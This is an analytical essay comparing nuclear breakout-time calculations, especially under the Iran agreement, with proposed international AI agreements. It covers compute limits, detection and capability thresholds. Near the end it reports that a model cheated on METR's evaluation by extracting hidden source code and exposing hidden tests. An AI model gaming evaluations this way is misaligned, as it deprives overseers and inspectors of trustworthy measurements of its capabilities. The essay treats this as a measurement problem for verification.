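# Where the nuclear breakout-time analogy fails for artificial intelligence

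## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and used

Breakout time is how long a party would need to go from what it already holds to a capability that an agreement prohibits, once it decides to do so. In nuclear arms control, where the term originated, it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb. It became the main measure used in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Since 2025, proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence have used the term for the time a party that broke such an agreement would need to reach a dangerous level of AI. How well the concept applies to AI depends on the inputs to the nuclear calculation, which is fairly simple.

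"Breakout" also has a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Simon Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute, a US think tank, distinguishes this from the technical sense, in which a state reaches weapons capability before diplomacy or military action can stop it. Breakout time refers to the technical sense.

### Fissile material and enrichment

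A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron strikes them and release more neutrons, so that a chain reaction can sustain itself. Uranium-235 (U-235) and plutonium-239 are both fissile. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction alone, and only 0.7 percent U-235, the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026). Enrichment raises the share of U-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent U-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, classes uranium above 20 percent as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent.

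The two kinds of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment relies on their tiny difference in mass. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, operators connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, where each machine passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. The machines that enrich uranium to 5 percent for a power station can also enrich it to 90 percent, as a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration points out in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Governments therefore calculate breakout times even for programmes that their owners call civilian.

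The calculation covers only the time needed to produce a fixed amount of fissile material. For highly enriched uranium, the usual amount is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg of U-235, which some specialists think is too high. The calculation leaves out the work of turning the material into a usable weapon, as a senior US official stressed when presenting the Iran agreement to reporters, in a briefing reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015). For Iran, the material was uranium, because the country had no plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

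### Separative work

In the standard case, a state enriches natural uranium from 0.711 percent to 90 percent U-235 until the product contains 25 kg of U-235. The product then weighs 27.8 kg. Enrichment also leaves a waste stream, or "tails", which in this example is 0.3 percent U-235.

The amount of uranium the plant needs follows from conservation of mass. Every gram of U-235 that enters leaves again, either in the product or in the waste, so the ratio of feed to product is

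F / P = (xp − xw) / (xf − xw)

where xp, xw and xf are the U-235 fractions of the product, the waste and the feed. With these numbers the ratio is about 218. The plant takes in roughly 6,060 kg of natural uranium to deliver 27.8 kg of bomb material.

The amount of effort is harder to define. A centrifuge running on a gas of one pure isotope separates nothing, even though it spins exactly as before, so the rise in concentration is a poor measure of what a machine can do. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, an explainer for the Federation of American Scientists, trace the solution to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 gave each kilogram of a mixture a "value" that depends only on its concentration x:

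V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure one. Separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in:

separative work = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and the result is in separative work units (SWU). The terms for the standard case are as follows.

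| Stream | Mass of uranium | Share of U-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 kg | 90% | 1.758 | 49 |
| Waste | 6,035 kg | 0.3% | 5.771 | 34,828 |
| Feed | 6,062 kg | 0.711% | 4.869 | 29,517 |

Adding the product and the waste and subtracting the feed gives 5,360 SWU, the figure that Barzashka and Oelrich also reach; call it 5,400. Most of the gain sits in the six tonnes of waste, which looks odd until one notices that enrichment is mainly a matter of sorting a very large amount of nearly useless uranium. (A state that already holds reactor-grade uranium has therefore done most of the work.)

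The 0.3 percent is a choice, since an operator can leave more U-235 in the waste, which uses more natural uranium but requires less separative work. Henderson, using a spreadsheet built by the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, gives 170 SWU per kilogram of product when the waste contains 0.4 percent, or about 4,700 SWU for the same 27.8 kg. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round figure of 5,000 SWU in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), a fact sheet he wrote while the Iran agreement was still being negotiated. None of these figures is wrong, and the differences between them change the estimated breakout time by less than a month.

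### From work to time

Dividing the work by the rate at which a state's machines perform it gives the breakout time. In 2015, by Heinonen's account, Iran had about 9,000 functioning centrifuges of its first-generation model, the IR-1, and each had been delivering 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At 1 SWU per machine:

5,360 SWU ÷ 9,000 SWU per year ≈ 0.6 years, or about seven months

At 0.75 SWU per machine, the same calculation gives nine and a half months. Heinonen used a rounder figure for the separative work required and the higher output per machine, and got six to seven months.

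The US government's estimate at the time was two to three months. The difference arose because Iran had about 9,000 more IR-1s that were installed but idle, and several tonnes of uranium already enriched to about 3.5 percent. Heinonen put the breakout time at three months if Iran fed that stock into the working machines, about three months if it switched on every IR-1 but began from natural uranium, and four to six weeks if it used both the enriched stock and every IR-1. Defense One compares the variables to sliders. More material, higher enrichment or more machines shorten the time, and a negotiator who wants to hold it steady can let one variable rise if another falls.

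These calculations assume that a state commits everything it has and runs into no problems. Real cascades break down, and operators need time to reconfigure them for higher enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) attributes much of the disagreement between published estimates to different guesses about how fast Iran could rearrange its cascades, how many machines would fail in the process, how many new ones it could install in the meantime, and how much material it would waste. Analysts often assume the worst case on purpose, because an estimate that is too short makes a government hurry unnecessarily, which is a less serious mistake than acting too late.

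### What the figure is for

A breakout time of seven months is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It has to be compared with how long other governments would take to notice a violation and stop it. Heinonen treats the required breakout time as the sum of detection time and what he calls action time, the time needed to bring the violator back into compliance. As a condition on an agreement:

breakout time > detection time + response time

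Detection time runs from the violation to its discovery, and response time runs from the discovery to the action that ends the violation. If the two together are shorter than the breakout time, a government that tries to build a bomb can expect others to stop it before it finishes, which gives it a reason not to start.

Heinonen also estimated the right-hand side. If Iran made no effort to hide its work, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's Board of Governors would need another week or two to act formally, for instance by referring the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran concealed its work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which are dust wiped from surfaces in and around a plant, and the laboratory results take at least two months. A second round to confirm the finding, with time for Iran to offer explanations, would add a month or more. In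 the seven-month case above, three months of detection would leave four for everything else. Heinonen considered three or four months "an extremely short time", and he warned that an argument over what counts as a breach could alone take many months.

If breakout takes the two to three months that the US government estimated, a concealed violation leaves no time to respond. JINSA (2022), a Washington security think tank, sets the minimum safe breakout time at about two months, below which the United States and its partners might fail to detect an attempt to build a bomb and respond effectively. By Heinonen's figures, that threshold is about right for an open attempt but too low for a concealed one.

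The IAEA had used similar reasoning since the 1970s, when an advisory group drew up the detection goals described in Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month if the material could go more or less directly into a bomb, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. It bases these goals on how long a state would take to turn each kind of material into bomb components. Cochran objects that the agency matched detection to the violator's timetable and left no time for a response. The agency itself estimates that a state could shape highly enriched uranium metal into components in seven to ten days. That is too short for IAEA staff to finish a report to the Board, let alone for the Board to report to the Security Council. Fast detection is of little use if breakout takes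 even less time, which is why negotiators later concentrated on keeping Iran far from having weapons-grade material.

The condition covers only a dash at facilities that inspectors already watch. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, Heinonen considered a "sneak-out" through secret plants the hardest violation to detect, and US intelligence agencies thought it the likelier route. A state relying only on hidden sites would need much longer to produce its material without its declared machines and stocks. But nobody can put a reliable upper bound on the detection time for hidden sites, so the inequality gives no assurance there. In Iran, separate monitoring addressed this gap by tracking uranium from the mine onwards and covering the manufacture of centrifuge parts.

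### The one-year standard of the Iran agreement

Breakout time had its greatest influence on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. President Obama directed his negotiators to secure a breakout time of at least one year, lasting at least ten years. They then looked for a combination of limits that would produce it. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published in April 2015, lists most of these limits. An annex to the legal text, which is hosted by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), makes them binding.

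| | Before the agreement | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 may enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Models used for enrichment | IR-1, with 1,000 more advanced IR-2m installed | IR-1 only | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment level | nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |

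The worked case shows why the negotiators needed to limit both centrifuges and uranium stocks. By Henderson's figures, enriching uranium from 3.67 to 90 percent takes about 63 SWU per kilogram of product, or some 1,760 SWU for a significant quantity. If Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept its ten tonnes of low-enriched uranium, those centrifuges, at 1 SWU a year each, would have needed about four months. If it had given up the stock but kept all 19,000 centrifuges, it would have needed less than three and a half months, starting from natural uranium. With both limits in place, 5,060 centrifuges starting from natural uranium need a little under thirteen months.

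The 300 kg that Iran could keep shortens the breakout time somewhat. The limit refers to the weight of the hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium and 7.4 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. If Iran used that stock first and natural uranium for the rest, the total work would fall to about 4,400 SWU. The breakout time would then be ten and a half months at 1 SWU per machine and fourteen at 0.75. So the official claim of about a year holds up, but "at least" a year requires the IR-1s to perform below the top of their range. Heinonen had already noticed how sensitive the result was. When the press reported on a deal at 6,500 centrifuges, he calculated about nine months and wanted to know what parameters Washington was using.

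By January 2016 the IAEA had verified that Iran had carried out its side of the deal, and the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* announced that breakout time had grown from two or three months to 12 months or more. The political argument also came to center on this number. Supporters in Washington said the 12 months gave other countries time to respond, while critics objected that the deal achieved "only" 12 months, and only for a decade. In an interview quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *A historic deal with Iran*, Obama described the deal as "purchasing" 13 to 15 years of assurance and conceded that breakout time would shrink almost to zero once Iran was running advanced centrifuges.

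The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time ranged from three to six months. By November 2024 it was a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group. Yet in the first year of that decline, the US State Department still judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. The Arms Control Association sensibly concludes that breakout time measures capacity but not intent. Every country has a breakout time, but governments worry about it only where they can imagine the country deciding to build a weapon.

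### What makes the calculation possible

Since the US strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, nobody outside government has been able to give a breakout time for Iran with any confidence. Holdren, writing in May 2026, calls it impossible to say. Separative work is as easy to compute as it was in 2015, but the public does not know how much of Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent remains within reach, or how many centrifuges survived. The calculation requires a known stock of enriched uranium, which was available while the JCPOA was in force because IAEA inspectors were in the enrichment and storage facilities every day and published the quantities each quarter.

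The calculation also needs a known enrichment rate. More than a decade of IAEA reports had established how much an IR-1 centrifuge delivers, and the United States reportedly ran a cascade of IR-1s to check its assumptions. The agreement's annex called for an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three centrifuge models before the deal took effect. The target was published, so Iran, the inspectors and the deal's opponents in Congress could all work from the same 25 kg figure, whatever they thought of it.

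Breakout calculations also assume that nobody can duplicate the material, a condition so obvious for uranium that the sources hardly mention it. The feed equation holds only because U-235 is conserved, so no more can leave the plant than went in. When Iran shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad in the months before January 2016, its stockpile shrank by that amount. To replace it, Iran would have had to feed fresh uranium through its centrifuges and repeat the separative work with inspectors present.

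## How breakout time has been applied to AI agreements

Few people who design agreements to limit AI have adopted the calculation behind breakout time along with the term. An early use of the term is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Under the heading "Breakout times", the agenda raises the question of how countries could lengthen them, perhaps by dismantling data centers, chips or chip production. Countries might also have to delete their most capable models and go back to weaker ones, because AI that can automate AI research could make breakout very short even for a party with little compute (the processing work used to train or run a model).

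### What the proposals count

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, sets limits on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would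 let a violator do more with the same compute.

Scher and colleagues discuss breakout time in response to the objection that, as long as AI chips exist, a country violating their proposed agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If governments instead decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept that this would make intervention much easier, but they keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI. The Iran negotiators needed breakout to take longer than detection and response. Scher and colleagues rely on fast detection and response to meet that condition, rather than on a longer breakout time.

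A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi, follows the Iran agreement much more closely. It too starts from a duration, in this case two to three years, and sets the limits to fit. The duration is the time needed to get from the best AI that the agreement permits to AI that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. Negotiators could trade the strength of the permitted models against the number of chips that one party may hold, much as they traded centrifuges against uranium stocks. By the proposal's estimate, self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the present pace, so a freeze at today's level would fall short of the target. Governments would have to destroy the model weights, the files of numbers that constitute a trained model, of some of the strongest systems. All of these limits and estimates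 rest on judgement, because there is no way to calculate a number of years from a given model and a given number of chips.

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes further towards one. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One branch follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research. The covert project's size is an estimate. The scenario's supporting analysis estimates that in the year before the deal, China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With a world stock of 200 million, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

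In that branch, the covert project needs until roughly 2044 to reach superintelligence, spending well over a decade on progress that an open race would have made in about a year. The project has one two-hundredth of the compute that the rest of the world devotes to AI research, so if progress were proportional to compute, a year of the world's work would take it 200 years. Ideas leaking from the legitimate projects explain at least part of why it moves faster than that. Plan A therefore holds back algorithmic progress and lets compute grow, on the reasoning that methods spread to a hidden project but chips do not.

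The growing stock of chips creates a further problem, which the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan models two countries that pause AI development together, one of them six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level is called the catch-up time. The time needed to detect the violation, plus the time the leader needs to restart, must be shorter than the catch-up time. This is the same condition as in nuclear breakout, except that the violator is trying to match the leader's AI rather than produce enough uranium for a bomb.

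The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and ideas spreading from the leader close a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. Starting from a gap G, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The follower has fewer ideas to borrow from the leader as the gap closes, so its progress slows. In this simple version of the model, a six-month lead takes twelve months to close if about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Gan's full model also lets compute double every six months during the pause. The catch-up time then falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, even if both countries comply throughout. Suppose the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the leader finds out ten months later. Under a standard set on the day of signing, that detection would count as timely,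 but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Gan asks much less of inspectors than the Iran negotiators did. A country complies if cheating is worth no more to it than cooperating, and in Gan's baseline a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it, though an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formulas, the most monitoring both countries would accept gives a detection chance of only about 49 percent at the start of the pause. As the catch-up time falls, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months of Plan A's intended five-year pause, that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. The 18.9-month figure is more precise than its inputs justify. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and takes the six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up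 from the AI Futures Project's own judgements. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, since more compute should speed up a violator under most assumptions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025) proposes that governments treat AI chips much like enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses it alongside other proposals that borrow the nuclear practice of controlling inputs. The strategy also relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking AI dominance, since a state that tried could expect its rivals to attack its data centers. In terms of the Iran calculation, chip controls limit how fast a violator can work, while the threat of sabotage shortens the response time.

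### The borrowed calculation

The AI version of the Iran calculation puts training compute in place of separative work and chips in place of centrifuges:

breakout time = compute needed to train the dangerous model ÷ compute available per month

In symbols,

T = C / (N × f × u × s)

where C is the compute needed, N the number of H100-equivalents, f the speed of each (10^15 FLOP per second), u the utilisation, or the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, and s the number of seconds in a month, about 2.63 million.

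Take a violator with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilisation. Its monthly compute is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.63 × 10^6 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

If the dangerous model requires a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, then

T = (5 × 10^26) ÷ (1.05 × 10^26) ≈ 4.8 months

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of any country's breakout time. The 100,000 chips are a fifth of the number in Plan A's covert project. The target is about 24 times the training compute of GPT-4, based on the figure in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, and nothing establishes that AI becomes dangerous at that size rather than at a tenth or ten times of it. Epoch AI does the reverse calculation, fixing the duration and working out how large a run could be. It finds that investing $244 billion a year for three years would support a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29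 FLOP.

The same formula can be applied to the chip numbers in the proposals, again at 40 percent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP per month | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips) | 1.7 × 10^22 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 100,000 (base case) | 1.05 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 4.8 months |
| 500,000 (Plan A's covert project) | 5.3 × 10^26 | 1.4 hours | 29 days |

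Under MIRI's two limits, someone who stayed within the chip limit would need five years to break the training limit. A large hidden cluster would break it in an afternoon. But Scher and colleagues set the training limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they note that existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, already exceed it. Breakout time measured to the treaty's legal limit can therefore be hours while the time to anything catastrophic is months or years.

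The bottom row is harder to reconcile with Plan A, because the formula gives the covert project 29 days and the scenario gives it more than a decade. The figures differ because the formula assumes that the violator already knows how to build the dangerous model and only has to train it, whereas the project in Plan A must first do the research that leads to superintelligence. Any breakout time quoted for AI should therefore specify whether it includes that research.

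The base case also depends on a number of assumptions that do not appear in the formula:

- One training run is enough. The violator spends no compute on failed runs or on the experiments that usually come before a large run.
- All 100,000 chips work together on that run from the first day to the last. A violator who had scattered them over several sites to hide them might not manage this.
- No chips fail, no new ones arrive, and training methods do not improve along the way.
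- The violator starts from scratch, as Iran would have done with natural uranium. A party that already holds a nearly sufficient model has less to do, and one that steals a finished model has almost nothing to do.
- The data center already exists. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at a case where it does not. To decide how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement that caps training compute, Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a run at the cap and is starting to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. If the violator in the base case also had to build first, at that speed, its breakout time would be nearly nine months.
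- The model is dangerous the moment training ends. The nuclear calculation has the same gap between material and weapon.
- Somebody knows that there are 100,000 chips. Other governments can only estimate a hidden stock. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *Is a pause enforceable?*, compare eight proposals for verifying a treaty or shutting AI down, and catalogue the points at which measures for detecting hidden capacity stop working.

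The Iran estimates could serve as a worst case, because most of what they left out would have slowed Iran down. The 4.8-month estimate cannot serve as one, because although failed runs would lengthen it, better methods would shorten it and a stolen model could bring it close to zero.

### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Some critics reject nuclear comparisons for AI altogether. They say that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. They also argue that software is hard to detect and changes too quickly for institutions modelled on the IAEA. Others accept part of the comparison. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a June 2026 article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that nuclear arms control, with its red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels,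 is the right template for governance but not for enforcement.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend the nuclear comparison but concede a good deal to its critics. Their example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nuclear verification depends on physical measurements like this one, which trained experts on either side can check, and Fujimoto and Benz write that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. They use the nuclear precedent anyway because the stakes are similar, the historical record is long, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. They say they put clarity ahead of a precise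 analogy. That is reasonable for their argument that military AI needs arms control, but a breakout time is useful only if it is precise.

Hatz gives the fullest reply to the critics. She searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, strategy or institutions, and reviewed the 43 that met her criteria. These works cover the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She argues that most of their uses of the comparison do not require nuclear technology and AI to be closely alike.

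The nuclear comparison can supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory of sabotage between AI powers without having to claim that a data center resembles a missile silo. The comparison can also supply warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading, as an attempt to lock in American dominance. An AI agreement that froze one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Past proposals of this kind also make radical ideas easier to discuss, since serious people once considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Hatz adds that differences between the technologies can be useful too, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

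Her sample leans towards authors who find the comparison helpful. She left out works that don't engage closely with a nuclear case or that make no recommendations for governing AI, so she was unlikely to include an author who simply thinks the comparison is a mistake. The 43 works are better evidence of how researchers have used the analogy than that it has led them to the right policies.

Her argument does cover much of what the AI proposals have borrowed. The condition that breakout time must exceed detection time plus response time applies to any prohibited activity that takes time and that others could interrupt, not just to those involving uranium. Gan's model, for example, keeps the condition but replaces all of its underlying assumptions. The habit of asking how quickly a party could break an agreement, not only whether it is complying today, also carries over.

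Borrowing a number from an analogy takes more justification than borrowing concepts. Hatz distinguishes the uses she defends from the direct transfer of a policy, which she says would require close similarity, and borrowing a breakout time is much closer to direct transfer. Iran's figure of about a year rested on a published target, a known number of centrifuges and a known output from each. The 4.8-month figure is calculated the same way, and the division is just as correct, but all three corresponding quantities are assumptions. They are no less uncertain because the analogy supplies useful concepts.

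The *required* breakout time, the minimum that an agreement should aim for, may be easier to borrow, but only in part. It depends on how fast governments act, and there is no obvious reason for them to deliberate faster about chips than about centrifuges, but it also depends on how long detection takes. Subtracting Heinonen's three months for detecting concealed enrichment from the 4.8 months would leave a little under two months for a response. But his three months reflected the pace of environmental sampling, which looks for uranium particles that a hidden training run would not leave.

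## The target: a set quantity of uranium and an uncertain level of AI capability

A breakout calculation starts from a target, the amount of material or level of capability the violator is trying to reach. For uranium, the target is 25 kg of U-235. For AI, the base case assumed a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a number with much weaker support.

### The significant quantity

The 25 kg figure is a convention based on physics. The IAEA defines this "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, considers it wrong to describe the figure as roughly what one bomb takes, or as the minimum a bomb takes, as people often do. The figure allows for processing losses, and it differs from the critical mass, the amount in which a chain reaction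 can sustain itself. It is used mainly to plan inspections, which inspectors aim to make often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity from a plant between two visits.

The IAEA's advisory group proposed the value in 1977 and, according to Cochran, offered its numbers as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The numbers are still in use. Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were technically indefensible and about eight times too high. The NRDC estimated that a 20-kiloton bomb takes 16 kg of highly enriched uranium if the designers have low technical skill, 9 kg if they have moderate skill, and 5 kg if they have high skill, and that a 1-kiloton bomb takes half as much.

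Breakout time is proportional to the target quantity, so these differences change it by the same ratio. The calculations in the table below assume that the NRDC's figures are kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, that enrichment starts from natural uranium, and that each IR-1 centrifuge delivers 1 SWU a year.

| Target | Separative work | Time with 9,000 IR-1s (Iran in 2015) | Time with 5,060 IR-1s (under the JCPOA) |
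|---|---|---|---|
| 27.8 kg (IAEA) | 5,360 SWU | 7 months | 13 months |
| 16 kg (NRDC, low skill) | 3,090 SWU | 4 months | 7 months |
| 9 kg (NRDC, medium skill) | 1,740 SWU | 2.3 months | 4 months |
| 5 kg (NRDC, high skill) | 960 SWU | 1.3 months | 2.3 months |

If the NRDC is right, the one-year breakout time that Obama's negotiators sought was closer to ten weeks for a state with excellent weapon designers. A beginner would need more uranium; the Hiroshima bomb, a crude design, contained about 64 kg of highly enriched uranium by Cochran's figures. Like the NRDC, the US Department of Energy uses a lower threshold than the IAEA, counting 4 kg of plutonium instead of 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore explains that the IAEA does not adopt the lower number because halving the quantity would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already short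 of money.

So politics and budgets help keep the uranium target at 25 kg, but the dispute over that figure has known limits. The most radical critics want to divide it by eight, and nobody claims that a bomb takes 25 grams or 25 tonnes. The parties also agree that the target is a mass of a particular isotope. An inspector can weigh the material and measure its enrichment, and anyone who prefers 9 kg can redo the calculation with that figure.

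### Measuring a dangerous level of AI

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, governments set a goal of defining an equivalent for AI, the point at which an advanced AI model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026, found that no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds had appeared.

In the meantime, AI developers wrote their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's, which included the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Only one of Anthropic's thresholds was defined quantitatively, by how much AI progress accelerated, and the company had not explained how it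 would measure that acceleration.

If an agreement did set a numerical limit on AI capability, it could use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests.

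How METR scored these attempts largely determined the result:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest, on the same set of tasks, and METR called none of the estimates robust. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-run trend in AI progress. The judgement may well be correct, but it is not a measurement. Under a treaty with a limit of, say, 40 hours, inspectors could not have determined whether this model was legal. They would also have to worry about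 the model cheating as well as the operator, a problem that does not arise with uranium.

Test scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that connects the model to the game, where it kept only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9 percent, at lower cost, with a second harness that preserved its internal reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

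OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the company turned on two similar settings. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes both kinds of result. It treats one as a measure of how models compare under identical conditions and the other as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second matters more to an arms-control inspector, since a violator would use every feature available, but the inspector can only test set-ups that somebody has already thought of.

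A high score on puzzle games is no evidence of danger. OpenAI's cyber threshold is closer to what an agreement would be meant to prohibit. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

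By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number, so OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra met it.

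"Cannot rule out" is almost the same wording as the IAEA's definition, in which the possibility of a bomb "cannot be excluded". Both standards are precautionary. But the IAEA made its judgement once for each type of material and expressed it in kilograms, while OpenAI has to make the judgement again for every model, with new tests, because the old ones leak into training data or become too easy.

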